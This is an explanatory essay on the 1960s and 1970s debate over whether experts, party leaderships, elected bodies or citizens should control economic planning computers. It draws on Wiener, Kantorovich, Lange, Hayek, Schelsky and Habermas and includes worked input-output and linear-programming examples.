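# Who should control planning computers: the 1960s and 1970s debate over experts and elected bodies

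## What the debate was about and who took part

In the 1960s and 1970s, economists, engineers, philosophers and politicians on both sides of the Cold War argued about who should control computers that draw up economic plans. Many of them expected these machines to plan better than people could. Planning a whole country's economy means fitting thousands of products together and deciding which uses to cut when something runs short, and no committee can work through all the combinations by hand. The debate was about who should set the computer's goals and who should have the right to reject its answer, even if it could compare policies better than any minister.

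People could easily skip both questions, even in small matters. *The Information of Machines and of Men Wizards and Technocrats* recounts its writer's conversation with an M.P. from a large French town. Asked how his city meant to get certain families to give up their homes to families in need, the M.P. answered, "I shall ask I.B.M.," meaning that the machine would make the selection. But the concierge, or at any rate the manager, already knew the 20 or 25 families concerned. The city lacked their consent, which a computer could not provide.

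Economic planning means deciding in advance, for a whole economy, what to produce and where to invest. Soviet factories had to follow the plan, while the French plan was mostly guidance. Here, "planning computer" means any computer system meant to draw up such plans or compare policies, whatever its makers called it. Technocracy is rule by people whose authority rests on technical knowledge rather than election. An elected body is a parliament, council or assembly whose members voters can choose and remove.

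Much of the debate's vocabulary came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener took the name from the Greek for "steersman" (Brain Pickings, 2018). The central idea is feedback, which is information about results used to correct the next action. A steersman sees the bow drift, turns the rudder and looks again. A planner does the same by raising the steel target in the next plan after hearing that factories are short of steel.

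Many of the critics came from socialist humanism, a current of thought from the 1950s to 1970s that opposed both Stalinism and capitalism and judged socialism by people's freedom and development. They believed a plan could meet all its targets and still fail if the people living under it had no say in it.

### The governing machine, 1948 to 1950

The question is older than the 1960s. Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out on 22 October 1948, and within ten weeks the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* had published a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a passion for logic. The headline referred to a future "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first responses to the book in the general press. At the time, there were almost no computers in the modern sense anywhere, and none in France.

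Dubarle started from what machines could already do. According to his article, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a machine could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, while a skilled human needed at least two days. Anti-aircraft devices estimated where a pilot would be a few moments later, and a machine that played decent chess looked feasible. Dubarle grouped these machines together because each gathers data and turns it into knowledge or a decision. He then asked why a machine could not collect figures on production and markets, take account of average psychology and the measures open to a government, and work out what would most probably happen. He also asked why such a machine should not cover all of a state's political decisions.

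He acknowledged that human affairs have only probable values, but thought this made the task harder rather than impossible. The anti-aircraft predictor already worked with probabilities, and a chess machine would show that calculation can find the most favourable decision, at least within limits. Government, in his view, resembled the games that the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed, but with more players and incomplete rules. A state that owned the machine would be the best-informed player at every level and the only one coordinating everybody else's decisions. Without violence, simply by playing well, it could leave any other player a choice between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

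Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. The obstacles were the volume of information and the way people react to results, which changes the rules of the game during play, sometimes very fast. He cited the Gallup poll, which had just miscalled Harry Truman's election. As far as he could judge, predictions would stay stable under only two conditions. Either most players would be unaware of what was happening, and skilled players would exploit this and might even work to keep them unaware, or people would willingly hand their decisions to one or a few privileged leaders. He therefore feared a world run for the "statistical happiness" of the masses, where the averages would look good but any clear-sighted person would find life worse than hell.

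The two conditions are the strong part of the article, but Dubarle offered them as a judgement, without proof. He also left out a third case, in which people understand the plan, argue over it, and then keep to it because they helped choose it. Much of the later debate is about whether that case can exist.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted Dubarle's review at length and called it "very penetrating". Dubarle had named economic phenomena and public opinion as things the machine might manage. The English translation left out economic phenomena, though it kept production and the market in the next sentence. Wiener agreed that the danger was real, but he did not think the machine would take over humanity by itself. He thought it was far too crude and had less than a thousandth of a person's independent purpose. It also could not yet allow for the huge range of things people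 might do, so it could dominate them only if individuals first became practically identical.

Wiener thought the nearer danger was that one person or a group of people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Leaders might even do this without the machines, by governing with techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought this had already begun on both sides of the Cold War, where machine-like groups of officials were making policy with the help of von Neumann's theory of games. He regarded bureaus, armies and corporations as machines made of flesh and blood.

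Wiener also wrote that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano because he was interested in the mechanism, not the music. Wiener warned that a decision machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, like the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father the money he wished for as compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn, on the other hand, is not bound to decide as its owners would have. He therefore wanted people to examine the principles a machine acts on before letting it decide anything about their conduct, because they would still be responsible for the decisions they handed to it.

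Part of this reassurance holds only while machines stay crude, though the warning about the people who use them does not depend on that. Wiener did not say which institution should do the examining, and his "we" could be a parliament, a laboratory or the whole public. But in the first edition of the book he attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he ascribed to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". Steve Heims quotes the passage in his introduction to a 1989 reprint. In cybernetic terms, such organisations lack feedback from below.

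In September 1950 the French review *Esprit* devoted an issue to cybernetics. Its editor, Albert Béguin, used the idea of a governing machine to attack a "race of technocrats" who wanted to lead societies by statistics and measurable efficiency alone. Dubarle himself had by then cooled on the idea. According to Triclot, he wrote in the same issue that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

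### Planning by computer becomes practical

In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener wrote that the automata he had barely forecast in the first edition, just over a decade earlier, had "come into their own", and that the social dangers had "risen well above the horizon". He had already warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that human criticism of a fast machine may come too late to be useful.

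Governments meanwhile had plans to put into the computers. France had drawn up national plans since the 1940s, and French readers had made cybernetics useful to planners. Triclot argues that cybernetics was mainly about signals in the United States, but in France it became a science of control and action, close to operational research, the mathematics of running organisations, which managers and planners favoured. In Poland, the economist Oskar Lange took up the planning calculation itself.

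Louis Armand was the public face of this mood in France. He was an engineer who had run the national railways and then Euratom, the European atomic energy body, and he spent the 1960s writing books about the future. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, describes Armand's dream of a railway that guides its own trains by feedback, with staff stepping in only when something unexpected happens. Armand's critics were thinking of a whole country run this way, which is a more ambitious idea. The philosopher Henri Lefebvre gave the name "cybernanthrope" to the person who admires machines and manages his own life by their standards. In 1967 he called the result a parody of self-management, which properly means the running of enterprises, or of the whole economy, by those who work in them.

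The two sides seldom talked. In 1963 Abraham Moles, a professor who headed the French cybernetics society, wrote an open letter to the Situationists, a group of radical artists and theorists. He proposed measuring how novel a situation was. Guy Debord, the group's leader, replied that thinking was not part of Moles's programming.

The Soviet Union reversed its position on cybernetics more abruptly, as Peters (2012) details in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*. In 1950 the leading literary newspaper placed Wiener among the "charlatans and obscurantists" of capitalism, and research libraries withdrew his book from ordinary circulation. A 1954 philosophical dictionary defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience that would turn workers into an extension of the machine. Lefebvre made a similar charge from the left in Paris thirteen years later, but Peters thinks the Soviet campaign had more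 to do with hostility to America than with anything in cybernetics.

By then the rehabilitation of cybernetics had begun. In 1952 Anatoliy Kitov, a military engineer, found a copy of *Cybernetics* in a secret library and decided it was serious science. He and his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, took an article to a philosophy journal, which sent them to the Communist Party for permission. Party officials agreed that the official line had to change, but gradually, and wanted public lectures first. The article appeared in 1955, with the mathematician Sergei Sobolev as third author. A year later Nikita Khrushchev, the party's First Secretary, called for automation to spread from single machines to whole factory departments, and from 1959 the state promoted cybernetics openly.

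In October 1961, just before a party congress, the Academy of Sciences published a volume called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. Gerovitch (2008) reports that it treated the whole Soviet economy as "a complex cybernetic system", and that Soviet cyberneticians proposed many regional computer centres to collect and process data for planning. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* reports that the party's Central Committee now also wanted to use cybernetics to optimise the economy.

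Soviet scientists and officials wanted somewhat different things from computer planning. Peters writes that the mathematics looked neutral to scientists tired of political interference. Officials saw a chance to keep full control of information without Stalin's violence. The publisher's summary of Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* describes Soviet cybernetics as a movement for radical reform that had become a shallow fashion by the end of the 1960s.

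### Humanists and planners in one book

Humanists and planners both contributed to *Socialist Humanism* (Fromm 1965), a collection of 36 pieces from East and West. Its editor, Erich Fromm, was a German-born psychoanalyst who wanted to join Marx with Freud. The contributors included the philosophers Herbert Marcuse, Ernst Bloch and Bertrand Russell, a strong group from Yugoslavia, Poland and Czechoslovakia, the American socialist Norman Thomas, the British welfare theorist Richard Titmuss, and Léopold Senghor, the president of Senegal. Wolfgang Abendroth wrote on planning and the classless society, and Paul Medow on mathematical economics. The last item was "The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum to the American president that dealt partly with automation.

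Fromm let the contributors choose their own subjects and, judging by the table of contents, most were not concerned with planning. His introduction, which also opens the Spanish edition, *Humanismo socialista* (Fromm, 1968), sets out their common ground. Earlier humanists had relied mainly on education to make people fully human. Marx held that people could be free and independent only in a changed economic system, with the means of production in the hands of the organised producers. Fromm feared that people were becoming prisoners of circumstances they had made. He expected a fully automated world with a working week of ten or twenty hours, and added in passing that this society would be planned, "if not socialist".

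Fromm left open who would do the planning. He admitted that the book leaned heavily towards philosophy and left the practical problems of organisation to its final part. He added that socialist writing in general had neglected many of these problems, including new forms of democratic participation and how to tell real needs from artificially created ones. Someone would have to settle how to tell these needs apart before a computer could start planning.

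In *Marxmanship*, his September 1965 review, the historian George Lichtheim pointed out that the book also had no Soviet authors. He found Medow's essay interesting but "only very tenuously linked to the general theme", which suggests that even a sympathetic reader still saw little connection between the economics of planning and the philosophy of freedom. He also wrote that the East European authorities gave philosophers some room in academic journals, on the tacit understanding that they left the exercise of power alone. Some of the people with the most direct experience of central planning therefore had little freedom to write about who should control it.

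### Four candidates for control

Four candidates for control recur throughout this literature. Khrushchev, Armand and Lefebvre can represent three of them, though Armand expresses an attitude more than a worked-out doctrine, and Lefebvre would have distrusted the computer whoever controlled it. The fourth is elected power, and its best-known case is Salvador Allende's Chile, though Allende was an elected president, not a parliament. According to New East Digital Archive, his government tried in the early 1970s to make economic planning more rational and more democratic through Project Cybersyn, a national network of telex machines, until Augusto Pinochet's coup ended the project.

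| Who would control the planning computer | Representative | Ground of the claim to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Louis Armand, French engineer and head of public enterprises | Technical knowledge |
| Party leaderships | Nikita Khrushchev, First Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party | The party's claim to lead society |
| Elected parliaments and governments | Salvador Allende, president of Chile | Votes |
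| Workers or citizens directly | Henri Lefebvre, French philosopher | Doing the work and living with the plan |

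## How a computer calculates an economic plan

A planning computer of the 1960s would have started from an input-output table, which shows how much each industry uses of every other industry's product. Producing fuel takes machines, and making those machines takes fuel, so a country that wants 60 units of fuel for its homes has to produce well over 60. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), that Soviet statisticians compiled an early "chesstable" of this kind in the 1920s and that the economist Wassily Leontief later developed the method with American data.

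### Making the quantities fit together

In a simple example, an economy has two products, fuel and machines. Producing one unit of fuel takes 0.2 units of fuel, 0.4 units of machines and 1 hour of labour. Producing one unit of machines takes 0.3 units of fuel, 0.1 units of machines and 2 hours of labour. The four figures for fuel and machines are technical coefficients, the amounts of each product needed to make one unit of either product. Statisticians can calculate them by dividing the amount of each product an industry used last year by the amount the industry produced. The coefficients therefore describe last year's methods, and the calculation assumes that the proportions stay the same at any scale.

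Planners then choose the final demand, which is what remains for consumption, investment and public use after industries have supplied one another. Suppose that in plan A they choose 60 units of fuel and 30 of machines. Producing those amounts uses up 21 units of fuel and 27 of machines, which the industries must also produce. That takes another 12.3 units of fuel and 11.1 of machines, and so on. Each round is roughly half the size of the last, and the totals settle at 105 units of fuel and 80 of machines, which economists call gross output.

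The same answer comes from solving two equations:

fuel output = 0.2 × fuel output + 0.3 × machine output + 60

machine output = 0.4 × fuel output + 0.1 × machine output + 30

For thousands of products, economists write the equations as x = Ax + d. Here x is the list of gross outputs, A is the table of technical coefficients and d is the final demand. Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. In the example, each unit of fuel in final demand requires 1.5 units of fuel output, and each unit of machines requires another 0.5. For plan A that makes 1.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 105.

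The formula gives a usable plan only if the rounds keep shrinking. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) states this condition as a requirement that the spectral radius of A be below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which each round multiplies the last one in the long run, and in this example it is 0.5. If producing a unit of fuel used up more than a unit of fuel, including the fuel used to make its other inputs, no amount of production would leave any for homes.

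Plan B reverses the priorities and leaves 30 units of fuel and 60 of machines.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel left for final use | 60 | 30 |
| Machines left for final use | 30 | 60 |
| Gross output of fuel | 105 | 75 |
| Gross output of machines | 80 | 100 |
| Hours of labour | 265 | 275 |

A country with 275 hours of labour could carry out either plan, and the arithmetic does not show which is better. Plan A needs ten fewer hours, but low labour use cannot be the only test, because a plan that produced nothing would need no labour. If the country spent those ten hours on extra fuel, plan A could grow to about 63.5 units of fuel and 30 of machines, since a unit of fuel for final use takes about 2.83 hours, counting the labour needed to make its inputs. The country would still have to choose between more fuel and more machines, perhaps between warmer homes this winter and more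 factories in five years.

The American economist Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel Prize with Kantorovich, began his own lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans, 1975), with this difficulty. Economists often define their subject as the study of the "best use of scarce resources". Koopmans pointed out that each noun and adjective in this phrase needs a further definition, which has to change with the circumstances of the decision.

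### Linear programming and shadow prices

An input-output calculation starts from a final demand that someone has already chosen. Linear programming finds the best feasible plan, provided that planners can write both the goal and the limits as linear formulas, in which doubling an activity doubles its effects. The formula for the goal, called the objective function, gives the quantity that the calculation maximizes or minimizes.

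Kantorovich came to the method in the late 1930s, after the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust brought Leningrad State University a problem about dividing work among machines. In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939), he reported that many other problems had the same mathematical form, including cutting material with less scrap, allotting farmland and routing freight. The standard methods of the time were useless in practice because they could require solving millions of systems of equations.

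Kantorovich's simplest example is a workshop that makes an item out of two parts. It has three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. In a day, a milling machine can make 10 of the first part or 20 of the second, a turret lathe 20 or 30, and the automatic lathe 30 or 80. If each machine splits its day to make equal numbers of both parts, the workshop produces 77 sets. The automatic lathe makes more of either part than a turret lathe does, but its advantage is much larger for the second part. Kantorovich therefore used the turret lathes only for the first part and the automatic lathe only for the second, and divided the milling machines between the two. This produced 86 sets, 11 per cent more, without any extra spending.

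The solution also gives a shadow price for each scarce resource, which is how much the objective would rise with one more unit of that resource. On Kantorovich's figures, a fourth milling machine would add about 6.7 sets a day and a fourth turret lathe about 13.3. A manager could see from these two numbers alone that another turret lathe was worth about twice as much as another milling machine. Larger changes can alter the best division of work, and then the old shadow prices no longer hold.

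Kantorovich wanted to use such valuations, which he first called "resolving multipliers", well beyond the workshop. He said in 1975 that an economy the size of the Soviet Union could not be run entirely from the centre, and that shadow prices could let local managers judge their decisions from the standpoint of the whole economy. He admitted that this would be hard in practice, because managers' superiors judged them by actual prices, and a region or industry that switched to the new valuations alone would clash with the others.

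Shadow prices also depend on the objective. In the workshop, the objective was the number of complete sets, and the state plan had already specified which products the enterprise should make. For a workshop that could choose how many of two items to make, Kantorovich wrote the objective as az + by, where z and y are the numbers of each item and a and b are their values in roubles. Raising a relative to b can change both the best plan and the shadow prices, but the method gives no way to choose a and b.

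Kantorovich wrongly thought in 1939 that most of these problems were specific to the Soviet system, because capitalist owners made whatever brought the most profit. Americans developed linear programming independently, and by 1975 he acknowledged that capitalist firms were using it successfully. Van de Panne and Rahnama show in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* that his method is equivalent to the American simplex method with a special rule for choosing the next step.

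Soviet economists were slower to notice Leonid Kantorovich's economic work. *Mathematics and Economics of Leonid Kantorovich* (2011) reports that it was hardly visible in the 1940s, although he finished the first version of his main book during the war. Under Khrushchev he found allies in the Academy of Sciences and, as *In the service of plenty* describes, trained a new generation of technocratic scholars who wanted to transform planning.

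### Lange's comparison of the computer and the market

Oskar Lange used these methods to reopen an argument from the 1930s. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that a system of equations could describe the balance of supply and demand in a socialist economy. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. Lange replied at the time that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand.

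In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange wrote that he would now give a shorter answer, which was that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", and he meant this fairly literally. When goods run short, the price rises, so buyers take less and producers make more until supply meets demand. In cybernetic terms this is feedback, carried out through people's buying and selling instead of a circuit.

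The computer's obvious advantage was speed, but Lange gave nearly as much weight to stability. Markets correct themselves late and often overshoot. When the price of a crop is high, for example, farmers may all plant more of it, causing a glut and a low price the next year. Lange thought the wider business cycle showed the same fault, and that a market might never settle. A computer runs its trial rounds before any factory acts on them, and its programmers can choose a procedure that is certain to settle. Each round of market adjustment also makes some people richer and others poorer, which gives the losers a reason to resist it.

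This advantage applies to the calculation more than to the economy. If a technical coefficient is wrong, the computer still converges smoothly on a plan, but the plan leaves some factory short of fuel, and the planners find out only when production stops. They then have to correct the plan while the economy is running, with delays much like those of a market.

Lange conceded that the market still had some uses. Some economic processes might involve too many products or too complex a set of equations for any computer, and a large enough machine might cost too much to build. Socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through shops, and he saw no point in replacing an institution that worked. A computer could forecast what people would buy, but sales in the shops would have to confirm the forecast.

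Lange thought the market was weakest in long-term planning. Present prices reflect present incomes, techniques and wants, and large investments change all of these. Building a television industry, for example, creates the demand for television sets, so no earlier price could have reflected that demand. Lange therefore argued that planners should take long-term investment out of the market, write down an objective function and the limits on resources, and calculate future shadow prices. He did not see the computer as replacing the market here, because he thought the market had never been able to do this job.

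Lange says almost nothing about who should choose the objective function. His example is maximising the increase in national income over a certain period, and he refers to the judgement of development policy without saying whose. A parliament, a party leadership or a planning office could make that judgement. The omission matters most for long-term investment, where by his own account present prices give little guidance and shoppers cannot correct the plan until years later.

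### Small models and large economies

Computers of the time were also far from achieving the solving time Lange claimed. The first Soviet input-output model, built in 1960, distinguished 157 products. The economist Alec Nove put the number of separately identifiable products in the Soviet economy at about 10 million, or an average of some 64,000 for each row of the model. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993), a defence of socialist planning by an economist and a computer scientist, cites both figures. A plan for "machines" as a whole does not specify which bolts a factory should make. Soviet instructions were too general, supplies failed to match needs, and managers bartered informally to fill the gaps.

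By 1975, according to Kantorovich, computers could rapidly solve linear programs with up to thousands of limits and hundreds of thousands of variables. Soviet planners had used such models for some branches of industry and for locating farm production, but had not found an effective and generally accepted form for the national plan. The data often contained large errors, or did not exist because nobody had needed them before. The models also described industry better than what consumers wanted. Kantorovich suggested one solution was to optimise industrial production and leave consumption to "traditional expert methods", which would give the experts a large say over what people could buy.

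Cottrell and Cockshott calculated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer running 200 million instructions a second would take to compute a full input-output plan for 10 million products. The textbook way of inverting the matrix needs a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of products, so it would take about 1.5 million years. Working in rounds, as in the fuel and machine example, and stopping after 20 cuts this to about three years. Most products use only tens or hundreds of others directly, so nearly all of the table's entries are zero and the computer can skip them. With 100 inputs per product, skipping them cuts the time to about 17 minutes.

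This counters the claim that the arithmetic is hopeless, but it does not prove Lange right. Cottrell and Cockshott conclude that computers good enough for planning a complex peacetime economy did not exist before about the mid-1980s. They also reject his idea of solving for supply, demand and prices all at once, because planners would need to know beforehand how consumers would respond to every possible set of prices. The 17-minute calculation produces a balanced plan for a given final demand but does not search for the best one.

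Linear programming does search for the best plan, but it had a theoretical gap of its own. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts explains that the known guarantees of efficient solution allowed the number of arithmetic operations to grow with the length of the numbers in the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes that dependence. Kalai (2026) counts it among the big advances in the field in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The algorithm changes the theory of how much computation linear programming requires, but planners still have to supply the objective function.

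### Whether planners can know enough

Hayek had a stronger objection than the number of equations. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) he argued that no single mind is ever "given" the data for the whole economy. Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which lorry is about to make its return journey half empty. Such knowledge is often tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot put it into words. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), in its summary of Hayek, adds that circumstances may change before a central office can react. Prices condense this scattered knowledge, so a buyer who sees the price of tin rise can use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce.

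In the two-product economy, this objection applies to the coefficients, before any calculation begins. A planner can write down that a unit of fuel needs 0.4 units of machines, but a foreman may know that an old pump would last another year if someone ran it more slowly, which would change the 0.4. The foreman may never think to report this, and then even a faster computer would calculate the plan from the wrong coefficient.

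Cottrell and Cockshott mostly leave data collection aside, but they sketch an economy-wide network of cheap personal computers in enterprises, with spreadsheets of production conditions and universal product codes. They respond at greater length to the economist Don Lavoie, who held that the real difficulty is creating relevant data, because nobody knows the best technique until someone has experimented. They agree that experiments are needed but deny that only capitalist entrepreneurs can carry them out. They argue that a socialist economy could set aside a fixed share of labour for innovation and let two or more agencies fund proposals, so that an inventor refused by one agency could try another.

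Cottrell and Cockshott do use prices for consumer goods. Shops would raise the price of anything in short supply, and planners would compare each product's price with the labour needed to make it, then expand production of the goods with the highest ratio of price to labour. Democratic politics would decide how much labour goes to investment, public services and personal consumption. For major investments, they want to combine expert opinion with democratic methods, in some cases a popular vote between rival programmes. They go well beyond Lange on control, but their proposal for innovation still depends on officials recognising a good idea before it has succeeded.

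### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that artificial intelligence weakens Hayek's case by turning tacit local knowledge into data that can be transferred and by letting a central office process more of it. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. If local knowledge cannot be transferred, the managers should own the equipment that depends on it, as Hayek would expect. If it can, central ownership produces more value whenever λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the gain from coordination and α is the share of a manager's contribution that she could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership produces more value when coordination raises the return on managers' efforts by more than 60 per cent.

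Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from firms such as Walmart, whose headquarters took over decisions about what each store should stock. This shows large-scale central coordination, but Walmart gets information from the market prices its suppliers charge and from the customers it loses to competitors, and a national planner might have neither source. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect decisions to stay local where there is little data on rare cases, where signals take too long to travel, or where the law requires it. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb doubts that their model supports conclusions about socialism. He adds that AI could also move knowledge away from the center, for example by letting a restaurant owner do forecasting that once needed a headquarters.

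Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes a harder version of Hayek's argument, that some knowledge does not exist until competition creates it, so no system can collect it beforehand. It gives the example of Sony's Walkman, which Akio Morita launched in 1979 even though the company's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The example is good, but it supports the argument less than the essay suggests, because Morita was a manager overruling his colleagues inside a large company. An innovation budget could in principle allow someone to do the same in a planned economy, provided the planners tolerated projects that their own forecasts had rejected and then let customers decide.

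Other recent work tries to express the dispute mathematically. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) treats economic calculation as the formal problem of deciding, for any economy and any policy objective, whether some allocation achieves the objective. It concludes that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. A computer can still solve a particular finite table, and the paper does not rule out an omniscient planner. On the other side, *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) proposes research on how AI and digital product data could serve a democratic economy within ecological limits.

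Fernández Salguero compared planning with a market in a simulated economy of 150 sectors. The average loss, which combined unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, was 0.10 for the planner, 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for an improved version of the market. He warns that this does not establish that planning is better. The planner, unlike the market's firms, could use the production table, and in a typical run about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm at all. The simulation also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero from the start, so it could not measure the abuse of power that Wiener had warned about in 1950.

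## The case for leaving decisions to experts, and the replies

In 1961 the West German sociologist Helmut Schelsky predicted that nobody would be in control of a technical civilisation, whereas Wiener feared that a small group would use planning machines to control everyone else. Schelsky thought experts would work out what the facts required, politicians would carry it out, and elections would continue without deciding very much. This is the boldest version of the case for experts because it rests on his claim that there would be less and less to decide, and does not depend on experts being wiser or more honest than politicians.

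### Schelsky's technical state

Schelsky (1950), in *Berechtigung und Anmassung in der Manager-Herrschaft*, had already discussed the American writer James Burnham, who argued that managers were becoming the new ruling class. Schelsky thought this idea rested on a common belief that bureaucracy had handed power to people who used to be subordinates. Schelsky (1961) went further than Burnham in the published lecture *Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation* ("Man in Scientific Civilisation"), arguing that the technicians do not rule either.

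The Dutch writer Bart van Steenbergen (1971) sets out the argument in *Het begrip technocratie*. In earlier societies, some people held power over others. A state that depends on complicated technology has to do whatever keeps the technology working, and Schelsky thought this necessity, which he called *Sachgesetzlichkeit* (roughly, the logic of the matter itself), would replace political norms and laws. The state would aim only to use its means as efficiently as possible. Better knowledge would also leave politicians less room to choose, until fully informed experts facing the same problem reached the same answer, which he called in English the "best one way".

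Schelsky claimed that democracy would lose its substance without a coup or a rewritten constitution. He thought parliaments could survive without real power, because putting a technical decision to a vote would only make it less effective. He also expected the state's experts to represent the general interest against the interests of particular groups.

He added that the state would monopolise techniques for influencing people and could therefore manipulate the popular will. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody rules. If officials can shape what voters want, somebody has to choose what voters should want, and that choice cannot be made on grounds of efficiency. *Schelskys Theorie des technischen Staates*, a paper from a 1986 congress of German sociologists, concludes that his theses do not directly indicate what new forms of social control would be needed.

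Still, the argument has force in economic planning. Suppose the parliament of the two-product economy votes on fuel and machines separately, and each time a majority prefers the higher figure, 60 units. Industries would then have to produce 120 units of each product, which takes 360 hours of labour, but the country has only 275, and no majority can change this. Somebody has to tell the parliament that it cannot carry out both decisions, and only people who can do the calculation are able to.

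Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2011) groups Schelsky with Hans Freyer, Arnold Gehlen and Ernst Forsthoff as "technocratic conservatives" who wrote when people in every political camp believed that governments could plan and steer industrial societies. Van Steenbergen points out that Herbert Marcuse described a very similar development from the left. Unlike Schelsky, who was resigned to this development, Marcuse condemned it.

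### Bell's narrower claim

The sociologist Daniel Bell gave the best-known American version in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). He argued that theoretical knowledge was becoming the main source of innovation and public policy. He used the term "intellectual technology" for methods such as linear programming and simulation, which replace intuitive judgement with explicit rules and are of little use without computers. Governments that relied on these methods would also rely on the people who understood them, so scientists and economists would gain influence.

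Bell expected politicians, not these experts, to make the final decisions, because technical advice cannot settle a conflict between groups that want different things. He even expected more political conflict than before. Workers have no obvious person to blame when a market closes their shipyard, but they can blame a planning office that decides to close it. Bell's position is easier to defend than Schelsky's, but it shows only that governments will need experts, which hardly anyone in the debate denied.

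### Habermas's three models

Jürgen Habermas gave the debate a useful framework in his essay "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", which distinguishes three ways in which politicians and experts can work together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* places him in the second generation of the Frankfurt School. He had written about related subjects as early as October 1954, when, according to Corchia's *Works of Jürgen Habermas (1952-2018)*, he published a newspaper report on an evening of lectures about automata and society. Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, dates the essay to 1963, but it first appeared in print in 1964, in a volume honouring the Swiss philosopher Hans Barth. An English version followed in 1970 in *Toward a Rational Society*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's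 *Jürgen Habermas* describes as partly a critique of technocratic structures in universities and politics.

| Model | Politicians | Experts | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisionist | Choose the goals | Supply the means | Elects the leaders |
| Technocratic | Approve what the experts find | In effect decide | Has little left to choose |
| Pragmatist | Revise goals as they learn what is possible | Revise methods as they learn what people want | Discusses both |

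Habermas took the decisionist model mainly from the sociologist Max Weber, who held that politicians can use science to work out how to reach a goal but not to choose the goal. In the two-product economy, the parliament would order 60 units of fuel and 30 of machines, and the planners would calculate plan A to produce them. But the parliament would have chosen its figures before it knew the trade-offs, so it might have asked for 60 units of fuel without realising how many machines it was giving up. The public has even less influence, since it elects the politicians but never discusses their goals with the planners, who could say what is possible.

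In the technocratic model, the planning office chooses the plan. If its objective function gives extra weight to machines because they raise future output, the computer returns plan B, and the minister reports that the economy requires 60 units of machines. A member of parliament who prefers warmer homes disagrees with that weight, but she now seems to be disputing arithmetic. Habermas objected that this model treats technical progress as if it ran by itself, when social interests push it in particular directions. He also denied that the reasoning that solves technical problems can solve practical ones. "Practical" here means nearly the opposite of what it means in everyday English. Voskuhl (2014) explains in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age* that it refers to ethics, politics and the nature of a good life.

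Habermas preferred the pragmatist model, which he associated with the American philosopher John Dewey. In this model, the planners might tell the parliament that people want warm homes, and that fuel is only one way to get them. If insulation cut the fuel that homes need from 60 units to 45, the country's 275 hours of labour would allow nearly 47 units of machines for final use instead of about 33, though some of these would go into making the insulation. Tenants might then say that they couldn't live in their flats during the building work, and the planners would have to recalculate. The planners' knowledge would have changed the goal from fuel to warmth, and the tenants' knowledge would have changed the plan.

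This discussion needs a public sphere, which Habermas (1964), in *The Public Sphere*, defined as the part of social life in which something like public opinion can form, with access guaranteed to all citizens. According to a biography that Voskuhl cites, he took as his model the atomic scientists who spoke publicly about the bomb. They had knowledge that voters needed, and they took it to voters as well as ministers.

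The pragmatist model fails when the public has no time, when officials keep the relevant facts secret, or when experts cannot explain their results in ordinary language. Habermas knew this and doubted that West Germany then had the conditions the model needs. The model also leaves out what happens when discussion ends in disagreement. Tenants and machine builders may understand each other perfectly and still want different plans. They then need a vote, and Habermas's essay covers how people should talk beforehand much better than who should hold the vote or what it should bind.

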